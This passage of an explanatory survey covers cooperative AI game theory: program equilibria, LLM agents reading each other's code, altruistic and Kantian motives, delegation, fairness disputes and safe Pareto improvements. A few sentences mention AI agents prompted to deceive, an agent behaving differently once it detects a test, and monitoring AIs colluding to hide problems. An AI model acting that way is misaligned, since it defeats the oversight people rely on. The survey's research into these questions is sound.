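|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the code is identical | Both cooperate | It defects | Both defect |
| Cooperate if there is a proof of cooperation (FairBot) | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof of defection | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| Cooperate 1% of the time, otherwise simulate and copy | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect 99% of the time |

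Even specialists can misjudge these rules. Another program defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". In an exercise they marked as easy, Critch and colleagues answered that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, given a long enough search, it defects against everyone. If the program defects, the statement is true because its "if" part is false. So a proof that the program will defect would make it defect, and Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

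Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, since it could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. They compare this to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker. Their alternative, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector before cooperating. Like Danielson's rule, it exploits unconditional cooperators.

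It is less clear that PrudentBot would work in practice. To prove that a FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that the FairBot's search will fail, which can take a much longer proof than showing that a search will succeed. Duclaux and colleagues found that when searches are limited, whether two PrudentBots cooperate depends on an open problem about the length of such proofs. PrudentBot is also an odd shared principle for agents that aim to do well as a group, because exploiting a cooperator lowers the total payoff from 6 to 5.

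### Too many equilibria

Program games make cooperation possible, but they also make many other outcomes stable. Tennenholtz proved that players can reach a combination of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if independent choices can produce it and it gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when the others try to keep their payoff as low as possible, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

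The theorem allows very unequal results. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other defects 60% of the time, but each always defects if the other's code is any different. The players' average payoffs are 1.2 and 4.2. The first player can't do better by changing only its own program, because the other program would then defect and the first player would get at most 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so is both players choosing Lo in Hi-Lo, because players can submit programs that ignore their partner's code.

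In the Battle of the Sexes, reading each other's code doesn't determine which player gets the 10. The shared coin toss that Istrate suggests would settle this fairly, but only if both players submit programs that follow it. A player who hopes to get the 10 every time may submit a different program. Barasz and colleagues note that applying FairBot's approach to other games turns them into coordination or bargaining problems but doesn't solve them. Players may also disagree about which division is fair.

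Competition between programs may favour the better equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In most of them, FairBot survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a program similar to tit-for-tat. However, none of the eight programs demanded an unequal split like the 60% defector's, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if some did.

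### What language models do with each other's code

Language models can read and write code, so researchers can test these ideas with AI agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand strategies written as programs. They showed 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct. It still got 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising labels. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

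They then had agents running the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each match lasted ten rounds. After each match, the agents read each other's code and rewrote their own, and they did this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff. Others were also told either to avoid deception and exploitation or to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins and can take coins that belong to their partner.

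The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally earned the most when paired with the cooperative kind, which lost only modestly to the other two. In a simulation where successful kinds of agent spread, the Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable results, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximizers took over.

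These programs didn't work much like FairBot. They used the partner's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and ended up close to tit-for-tat, which ignores the partner's code. The agents still reacted to each other's code when they rewrote their programs between matches. The cooperation may therefore be due more to repeated play than to programs reading each other's code, and a one-shot game would be a better test of program equilibrium.

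### Can anyone read a neural network well enough?

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than a few lines of readable code. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. If so, FairBot would defect without a proof, even against a network that was going to cooperate. Critch and colleagues see some benefit in this difficulty, because it gives developers a reason to build agents whose cooperation is easy to verify.

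An agent can simulate its partner without understanding the partner's network, but this works only if the partner behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this kind of condition is essential. If each player can always change what its program does in the game without changing anything its partner can observe, reading programs adds nothing. If players also don't randomise over programs, the only stable outcomes are equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. An AI agent that can tell when it is being tested could change its behaviour in the real game in this way, without its partner observing any difference.

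Programs can also cooperate with only partial information about each other. In further simulations with the same eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a clue about its partner's identity. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the clue removed. When programs required 80% confidence to cooperate, the result switched from only defection at 47% transparency to full cooperation at 48%. When they required 50% confidence, the threshold was 7% or 14%, depending on the type of clue. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. The partner was always one of eight known programs, which makes a clue far more useful than it would be with an unfamiliar neural network.

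Developers may use some AI systems to check the work of others, and Duclaux and colleagues also warn that systems that can read each other well might cooperate to hide problems.

Agents can avoid having to read each other's networks by letting something simpler make the decision. An agent could write a short program to play for it, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also represents agents' strategies as code, and uses language models to interpret it. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating prompts as programs, with a language model carrying them out. Two agents that use the same model could then exchange prompts and run each other's. But users may not want to reveal their prompts, which could include the highest price they would pay. A defector can also show its partner a copy of FairBot, unless something ensures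 that the program or prompt an agent shows is the one that makes the decision.

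## Would agents that care about each other still fail?

Agents that cared about each other's results might not need to read each other's code, because each would be less tempted to take advantage of the other. Economists often model caring by having an agent value an outcome at its own payoff plus w times its partner's. The agent is selfish if w is 0 and cares equally about both payoffs if w is 1.

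### Caring in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5w, because the partner gets 5, and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is then better when w is above 1/4. An agent with w above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, and one with w below 1/4 always defects.

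When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The table shows what each outcome is worth to two agents with w = 1/2.

| Value when w = 1/2 | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is a new coordination problem, similar to the divergence game. In both of the equilibria without randomising, one agent cooperates and gets 0 points while the other defects and gets 5, but the agents have no basis for choosing which of them cooperates. If they randomise, each cooperates two thirds of the time in equilibrium. They then average about 2.56 points each, much better than the 1 point that two selfish agents each get, but both still defect in one game out of nine.

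With Gold and Sugden's payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, agents with w above 1/4 face a different problem, something like a Stag Hunt, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when w is 1.

Caring agents are easy to exploit, like team reasoners who value the total payoff. With the standard payoffs, an agent with w above 1/4 cooperates even when it knows its partner will defect.

### Caring when the agents already want to match

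In the Stag Hunt, an agent with w = 1 values hunting stag at 8 if its partner also hunts stag and at 3 if its partner hunts hare. It values hunting hare at 3 if its partner hunts stag and at 4 if its partner also hunts hare. Stag is therefore the better choice if the chance that the partner hunts stag is above 1/6. For a selfish agent, that chance must be above 2/3. The threshold is lower for the caring agent because it counts the harm to a partner left hunting stag alone. But two caring agents that expect each other to hunt hare will still both hunt hare, because they then value hare at 4 and stag at only 3.

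Caring about each other also helps in the ten-player hunt. A selfish hunter needs each companion to be about 94.5% likely to hunt stag before joining them, while a hunter who cares equally about everyone needs only about 73%. The threshold is lower because joining raises the group's total payoff by 188 if the other nine all hunt stag, and lowers it by only 12 if any of them doesn't.

In Hi-Lo, as Colman and colleagues showed, caring changes nothing, so two agents that expect Lo from each other still choose it.

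In the Battle of the Sexes, agents with w = 1 value meeting at either event at 17, so they no longer disagree about where to go, but they still have to choose the same one. Agents that care only about each other do worse if each goes to the other's favourite, because the football fan ends up at the ballet, the ballet fan ends up at the football, and both get 0.

### When kindness weakens a threat

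In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a partner's first defection. Agents with w above 1/4 can't credibly make this threat, because each would rather cooperate even when the other defects. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark showed in 1988 that altruism can make long-run cooperation harder, partly because altruists punish each other less harshly.

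With the standard payoffs, another threat would work for patient agents with w between 1/4 and 2/3. They would have to agree beforehand that whoever defects first must cooperate from then on while the other defects. Once this began, neither would want to deviate.

People can also exploit each other's kindness. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull pointed out in 1988 that someone who expects help from a caring relative may save too little for old age. Both could be better off if the relative could commit to not helping.

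### Acting as if everyone did the same

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) studies a different motive. An agent with this motive, called Homo moralis, maximizes (1 − k)π(x, y) + kπ(x, x), where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against a partner who plays y. The first payoff is what the agent gets given what its partner actually does, and the second is what it would get if its partner also played x. The agent is selfish when k is 0 and purely Kantian when k is 1.

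With two agents, this is the same formula as for agents that expect similar partners to switch with them, with k in place of the similarity b. The thresholds are therefore the same, and an agent with k above 1/2 leaves the worse equilibrium in both Hi-Lo and the Stag Hunt. An altruist never leaves the worse equilibrium in Hi-Lo, however large its w, because switching alone gives both agents nothing.

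Homo moralis values doing what would be best if its partner did the same, even when it knows that it will act alone. It doesn't have to believe that its partner is similar to it.

The table compares pairs of agents that give the motive full weight.

| Game | Two altruists (w = 1) | Two Kantians (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | Both stag or both hare | Both stag |
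| Hi-Lo | Both Hi or both Lo | Both Hi |
| Battle of the Sexes | Either match | Each picks its own favourite half the time |
| Divergence game | Either way of splitting up | Each tosses a coin |

Like Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, altruism does badly when agents need different roles. Altruists don't know which role to take, but if they do settle on roles, each is happy to keep its own. Two Kantians keep randomising, because each considers only choices that both could make.

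Ariel Rubinstein suggested an example to Alger and Weibull in which Kantian reasoning does harm. Suppose everyone in a country chooses option 1 and gets 0.5 in each meeting. If one player switches to option 2, that player gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both choose option 2, both get 0. A selfish or altruistic visitor chooses option 2. A Kantian visitor chooses option 1 with probability 0.6, because that would be best if everyone did it. The Kantian visitor then averages 0.7 instead of 1, and the local player averages 1.1 instead of 2.

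Moral agents can be more useful as leaders in a group. Suppose 100 agents are stuck on Lo, and each must make the same choice in its games with all the others. Selfish agents switch to Hi once more than a third of the others have switched, while agents with k = 0.4 need only 11%. Agents with k above 1/2 switch immediately. If there are 12 of them, another 22 with k = 0.4 follow, and those 34 are enough for the selfish majority to switch too. With only 10 leaders, nobody would follow, and the leaders would lower everyone's payoff.

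### Which motives survive

Alger and Weibull also asked which preferences would survive if an agent's success depended only on its own payoffs. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. A preference is stable if agents who have it earn more than newcomers with a different one, as long as the newcomers are few.

The result depends on how often agents meet their own kind. Let s be the probability that a rare newcomer meets another newcomer. If the residents play y and the newcomers play x, a newcomer earns (1 − s)π(x, y) + sπ(x, x) on average. Homo moralis maximizes this same quantity when k equals s. Residents with that k therefore make the choice that would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can earn more by choosing differently. The proof assumes that the residents have a single best reply. Agents with other motives can also survive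 if they make the same choices as the residents.

For siblings who inherit their preferences from the same two parents, s is 1/2, and for half-siblings it is 1/4. If graduates learn their business values at school, s is the share who go into business with a former schoolmate. Alger and Weibull therefore expect the same person to behave more morally within the family than in an anonymous market.

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that the stable k is zero when meetings are entirely random. Moral AI agents are therefore likely to lose out in an open market if users switch to whichever agent earns them more. Even among siblings, the stable k is 1/2, which is only just at the threshold for leaving Lo. Moral agents may do better if agents can see each other's motives, because partners can then treat a moral agent differently.

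### Learning agents with social motives

Before language models became common, researchers tested social motives in agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) replaced an agent's reward with the average of its own and its partner's (w = 1). In their simplest game, an agent earns 2 if both hunt stag and 1 if it hunts hare. If hunting stag alone earns 0, this change lowers how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt stag, from 1/2 to 1/4, before hunting stag is its better choice.

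Making one agent in a pair prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because a selfish partner that learns alongside a stag hunter also learns to hunt stag. A developer could therefore raise its own agent's payoff by making it care about its partner. This works only if the partner learns, because an agent whose partner keeps hunting hare would do better to be selfish.

One prosocial agent had less influence in larger groups. Making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances when five agents were arranged in a star, but a single prosocial agent made little difference when all five were connected to each other. In a weakest-link game, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

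The way Peysakhovich and Lerer defined caring may partly explain this failure. Each agent gave half the weight to its own reward and half to the group's average. It therefore still counted 60% of the reward it lost through its own effort, but counted a benefit to everyone as if only one agent received it. Suppose each unit of the lowest effort adds 2 to everyone's reward, and each unit of an agent's own effort subtracts 1 from its own reward. A selfish agent then needs at least a 50% chance that all the others will also raise their effort before raising its own is worthwhile. An agent that cares in this way still needs 30%, but one that valued the group's total reward would need only 10%.

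Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested agents that had to learn more complicated behaviour. In one game, two agents moved around a grid where they could collect plants or work together to catch a stag, but an agent that met the stag alone lost points. Making only one agent prosocial helped little. The stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone during early learning and so learned to avoid it. Even an agent that cares about others has to come across the good outcome before it can learn to aim for it.

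In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards. An agent lost some reward when others were ahead of it, which the researchers compare to envy, or when it was ahead of others, which they compare to guilt. Enough guilt turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt. An agent that loses more than 0.4 points for each point it is ahead prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but still defects against a defector.

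Groups of five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. When all five agents felt guilt, the group learned to have two of them do most of the cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. A single envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those who took too much, but this was very wasteful, since each fine took away 50 apples' worth of reward from the target and one apple's worth from the punisher.

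Some of the benefit came from faster feedback. Through the social rewards, agents learned immediately that they were doing something harmful, long before the apples ran out, and delaying these rewards removed the benefit. Other agents could also exploit guilty ones, so guilt worked only when most of the group felt it.

### Training and prompting language models to care

According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues used similar rewards to train an existing language model further on games. They used separate rewards based on utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by its results for everyone, and deontological ethics, which judges it by whether it follows a moral rule. The model applied what it had learned to other games, but *MoralReason* argues that this is weak evidence of a general moral disposition, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training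 games.

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used the formula for Homo moralis to calculate what a selfish player and a moral player would do in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. This method lets a developer specify a motive precisely and produce training examples cheaply. But the calculations assumed fixed beliefs about the partner, so a model doesn't learn from the examples how to adjust when it has reason to expect the partner to act differently.

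Prompting is simpler. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) told GPT-3.5 to play a cooperative, competitive, altruistic or selfish character. The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against several kinds of partner, and a one-off game in which it decided how much of a sum of money to give away. It followed the descriptions to some extent, more clearly in the giving game. The repeated game provided some evidence that cooperative characters cooperated more with partners that also cooperated.

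Phelps and Russell also describe an earlier experiment in which the economist John Horton told models to care only about their own payoff, about the two players' total payoff, or about fairness. In one choice, the model could take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. An agent with w above 1/4 should prefer the second option. The instructions had the expected effects on the newer versions of GPT-3 but no effect on the older ones.

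These models are now several generations old, as are most of those in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which placed agents in repeated games where one choice was clearly the moral one. None of its models consistently behaved morally when that went against their interests. GPT-4o-mini did best, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B did worst. Agents often behaved worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma or after an opponent had behaved badly. How much such agents seem to care depends on the game and the partner, so a single w describes them poorly.

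A prompt can also encourage reasoning closer to that of Homo moralis. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in GovSim, the shared-resource simulation described earlier. Agents used the resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This reasoning suits harvesting because every agent can follow the same limit.

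### Agents that act for somebody else

An agent that works for a user has to care about that user first. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which each person, or principal, leaves all their choices to their own agent. Each outcome has separate payoffs for the agents and the principals. This distinguishes a failure of control, in which an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from a failure of cooperation between agents.

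In a version of their example, two self-driving cars each choose a motorway or a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the motorway, they get 3 each, and if both take the beach road, they get nothing. Cars that want exactly what their passengers want both take the motorway and average 3, although they would average 4 if they split up. If the cars care about each other with w above 1/3, each wants the road the other doesn't take, so they have to work out who gets the motorway.

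Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment by comparing an agent's payoffs with its principal's, after putting both on a common scale. The result is 1 if the two have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. A separate measure is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close. The two cars would score 1/2 on this measure if they averaged 3.5. Sourbut and colleagues also measure how well each agent pursues its own goals and how similar the agents' goals are.

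Perfect alignment between agents and their principals provably isn't enough to prevent bad results, even if the agents always choose their best reply. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gets 100 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and its partner gets 0. Two perfectly aligned agents both defect, so each principal loses 99 of the 100 points they would have had from cooperation. Agents that cooperate perfectly can also produce a bad result if they pursue goals their principals don't share.

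Even together, alignment and cooperation guarantee only an outcome on the principals' Pareto frontier, which may not be the outcome with the highest total value. Suppose one plan is worth 4 to the first principal only, and another is worth 10 to the second principal only. If the first principal's agent expresses the same preferences on a scale three times as large, the agents compare 12 with 10 and choose the first plan. The agents therefore also need to weight the principals' preferences correctly relative to each other.

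Sourbut and colleagues tested their measures in randomly generated games, usually holding the other measures at 0.9 while they varied one. Principals did better on average as each measure rose. In small games with about ten outcomes, alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating was fairly easy. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data than capability, since observers may never see what the agents could have achieved by acting differently.

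An agent that cares about other agents' users is less aligned with its own user, according to the alignment measure in these experiments. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, raising w from 0 to 2/3 lowers an agent's alignment from 1 to about 0.64. But if both agents have a w just above 2/3, each user gets 3 instead of 1. If one agent does and the other is selfish, the caring agent's user gets 0.

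## What happens when agents follow different principles of fairness?

Agents that care about each other's users still have to decide how to divide what they can gain together, and reasonable principles lead to different divisions. Suppose two agents can settle on one of three deals, and both get nothing if they insist on different ones.

| Deal | First agent | Second agent | Total | Product | Worse-off agent gets |
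|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

An agent that wants to maximize the sum of the two agents' payoffs insists on deal A. One that wants to maximize the product of the payoffs, as in the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950, insists on B. One that wants to maximize the lower payoff insists on C. All three principles are impartial, because none depends on which agent is which. But two agents that follow different principles get nothing, even though both prefer any of the three deals to getting nothing.

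Two of the principles also require the agents to compare their payoffs. Each agent's payoffs express only that agent's preferences, so multiplying all of the second agent's payoffs by five would describe the same preferences. Deals A, B and C would then be worth (12, 10), (8, 20) and (5, 25). C would now have the greatest total and A would be best for the worse-off agent, the reverse of before, while B would still have the greatest product.

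Nash's solution avoids this problem but depends on what each agent would get without a deal. If the second agent could get 3 on its own, it would refuse A, and its gain would be 1 from B and 2 from C. The product of the two agents' gains would then be 8 for B and 10 for C, so Nash's solution would pick C. An agent can get a better deal by improving its fallback, which some people would not consider fair.

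### Agents trained on different principles

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when learning agents bring different principles to a game. One of their games is a lopsided Battle of the Sexes, in which two players each choose between two concerts. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximizing the total payoff means choosing the first concert, while maximizing the worse-off player's payoff means choosing the second. Tossing a fair coin to decide between the concerts gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the greatest product.

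The ordinary Battle of the Sexes is easier, because a shared coin toss between the two events satisfies every impartial principle. Some unequal games are also easy. For example, if the two matching outcomes have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle selects the second. Agents have more trouble coordinating in unequal games where each side can defend its favourite outcome as fair.

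Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four repeated games and then paired agents from separate training runs. The agents generally cooperated with these new partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the other two games, the lopsided concert game and a lopsided Coin Game, agents did slightly worse with new partners that had learned the same principle and much worse with those that had learned a different one.

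In the lopsided Coin Game, the agents get the greatest combined reward by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. An agent that dislikes inequality narrows the gap by sometimes letting the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. Agents that aimed for the greatest combined reward mistook some of these solo collections for cheating and punished them.

To prevent such mistakes, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable principles. Before punishing a partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following another principle on the list. If so, the agent picks a principle from its list again at random. With two principles, each new pick has an even chance of producing a match, so agreement takes two picks on average. Results improved considerably even when only one agent was flexible, and in the concert game coordination failed only when the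 two lists had nothing in common.

A flexible agent, which accepts more than one principle of fairness, ends up following the principle of a partner that accepts only one. In the concert game, the player who could have had 4 per round gets 2 with a partner that insists on equality. This is still better than the 0 it would get if it also insisted on its own principle. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent if it expects the others to build flexible ones, but two stubborn agents with different principles get nothing. These were small games in which agents knew each other's payoffs. Agents that had to guess what a stranger wanted would find it harder to tell whether the stranger was following a different principle or cheating.

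### Agents from different developers

Developers who agree on a principle can still build agents that clash. Suppose two developers each choose Nash's solution for the repeated concert game and train their agents to alternate between the concerts. If one agent starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, they will miss each other every time. This is the equilibrium selection problem again, and the shared principle doesn't solve it because several equilibria satisfy the principle equally well.

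In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges builds on Jesse Clifton's work to describe a second difficulty, the prior selection problem. A prior is what an agent believes before it has evidence about its particular partner. Separately built agents may have different priors, perhaps because their training started from different random numbers or involved different partners.

Suppose one agent demands a payment of 10 and threatens damage that would cost its target 100 and itself 20. Some agents can bind themselves to carry out such threats, while others only bluff. The target should pay if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 10%. The threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 30%, so it expects to be paid and binds itself. But the target puts the chance at 5% and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat and both lose. If both had started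 from 5%, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to make the threat.

Torges argues that neither intelligence nor good alignment with developers removes these problems. He compares them to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but still came close to one. He also cites research on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People who grew up with different expectations of a fair offer could easily fail to agree, and separately trained agents could too. The evidence from games between people of different cultures is weaker, because distrust of strangers might also explain why they cooperate less.

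### Racing to commit

An agent can get its favourite deal by making itself unable to accept any other. Suppose each agent in the three-deal example can either bind itself to its favourite or wait. An agent that waits gives in to one that has bound itself, and if both wait, they settle on B.

| | Second agent binds itself | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent binds itself | 0, 0 | 12, 2 |
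| First agent waits | 5, 5 | 8, 4 |

This is a game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, the first binds itself a third of the time and the second four ninths of the time. They clash in about 15% of games, and their average payoffs are 6.67 and 3.33, so both do worse than if they had agreed on B.

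If the agents can act at different times, each wants to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how this can lead agents to make commitments before they have thought them through. Committing first works on the agents he has in mind because they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether a partner's past bad behaviour created their present options. Once the first agent has bound itself to A, the second can get 2 or nothing, so it takes the 2. But if each agent sees the other's actions only after a delay, both may bind themselves before either finds out.

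An agent could adopt a policy of refusing deals that a partner forces on it in this way. The policy protects the agent only if the partner learns of it before committing to a demand. If the partner has already committed, it can't change its demand, so the agent refuses and both get nothing.

More capable agents might find a solution, but nobody seems to have a convincing one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure by committing before it simulated its rival. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, and then suggested only that the proposal might keep slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

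### Making the clash less costly

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a different approach, making a dispute less destructive without settling who should win it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the dispute would have gone.

In one example, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country lets a commission decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or keep the army at home for defence.

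| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also do without an army and demand the desert by sending only its leader, but an armed neighbour would then invade, so neither country disarms alone. The two parliaments can instead disarm together by telling the commissions to send only leaders and rewarding the commissions as if a clash between leaders were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same table as before and should make the same choices. But where there would have been a war, two leaders now meet in the desert without armies, and each country actually gets 1. The other three results are worth the same as before.

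If the commissions randomise as they would in equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country's average payoff is then 0.75, and the new instructions raise it to 1. The parliaments don't need to know or agree on these odds to see that the new instructions can't leave them worse off.

For the scheme to work, the instructions must be binding and visible, and each must apply only if the other country gives the same one, since a country that disarmed alone would get −5. The commissions must make the same choices in games with the same structure, and never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does. They must also keep treating a clash as harmful. If they treated it as worth 1, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have won it and received 2 would get only 1.

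### Programs that renegotiate

AI agents could carry out similar schemes by reading each other's programs. Program games have so many equilibria that players can easily submit programs that belong to different equilibria. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each player expects the other's program to give in to a firm demand, both submit programs that always choose their own favourite slot, and the meeting never happens.

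One proposal is to add a second stage. A program first works out what the two original programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement, such as the third slot, they switch to it. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. A player therefore does no worse by adding this stage, as long as other programs don't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

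The players still have to accept the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list all the improvements it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's list. They show that, under certain assumptions, each player has reason to accept enough improvements to guarantee each player at least its own worst payoff on the Pareto frontier.

In the three-deal example, these minimums are 5 for the first agent and 2 for the second, which is what each would get by giving in completely. The first agent can accept improvements that give the second agent exactly 2, because they give it no reason to stop accepting deal A. Likewise, the second agent can accept improvements that give the first exactly 5. Both lists then include the result (5, 2), which the agents could reach on average with a lottery over A, C and no deal.

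The assumptions are demanding, since players must be able to read each other's programs exactly and be certain that nobody will respond to a longer list by becoming less generous. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their method can't guarantee anything better than these minimums, although both agents would prefer B in this example.

A better fallback can leave agents worse off if it leads them to bargain harder. Suppose a clash in the race to commit led to (5, 2) instead of (0, 0). Neither agent would then risk anything by committing. If both always did so, they would get 5 and 2 every time, less than the 6.67 and 3.33 they averaged when a clash left them with nothing. The better fallback is safe only if agents choose their demands as if it weren't available.

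In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) deal with this by changing the payoffs without changing the players' incentives. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players first commit to particular actions and payments for each combination of choices, then write "dare" or "swerve" on paper. The second player also has an option that gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing. The second player would never choose this on its own, but it gives the pair more to share.

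| Written choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player should still dare or swerve as they would have before. A clash is still bad for the players, so they don't have to pretend that it is.

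Without the extra option, every outcome except the clash gives the players a total of 6, so 6 is the most they can share. They can then sell a bet to an outsider. They agree never to crash in reality, but if both write "dare", they pay the outsider 24 and end up with −9 each, as before. If each dares one time in six, the bet is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and selling it at that price raises the players' average total from 5.33 to 6. Only the outsider needs to estimate how likely a clash is, since the players gain from any positive price.

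Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Safe improvements were much more common when players could combine written choices with payments than with earlier methods. However, random games may not resemble the disputes AI agents will have, and the method needs commitments that both sides can enforce.

### Can a higher principle settle the dispute?

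A dispute can have several safe improvements that favour different sides. In a variant of the desert example, the parliaments could agree that a clash between leaders lets Aliceland take the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this to the original scheme, but Bobbesia would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other side demands, since avoiding the war usually benefits both. But this gives the other side a reason to demand the improvement that suits it best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they let players shift gains from one to the other.

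Any rule for choosing between principles will favour one side, so the agents have to bargain over the rule too. Torges describes this as "incompatibility problems all the way down". The agent working in Rust was similarly bargaining over the rule when it looked for a test it would win.

The dispute may be easier to settle at the higher level, though. Suppose the first agent in the three-deal example wants A and the second wants C. One rule is to toss a coin between the two proposals, which gives them 8.5 and 3.5 on average. Another is to take the middle deal, B, which gives them 8 and 4. The first agent prefers the coin and the second prefers B, so they still disagree, but each now has only half a point at stake.

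| | Original dispute | Dispute over the rule |
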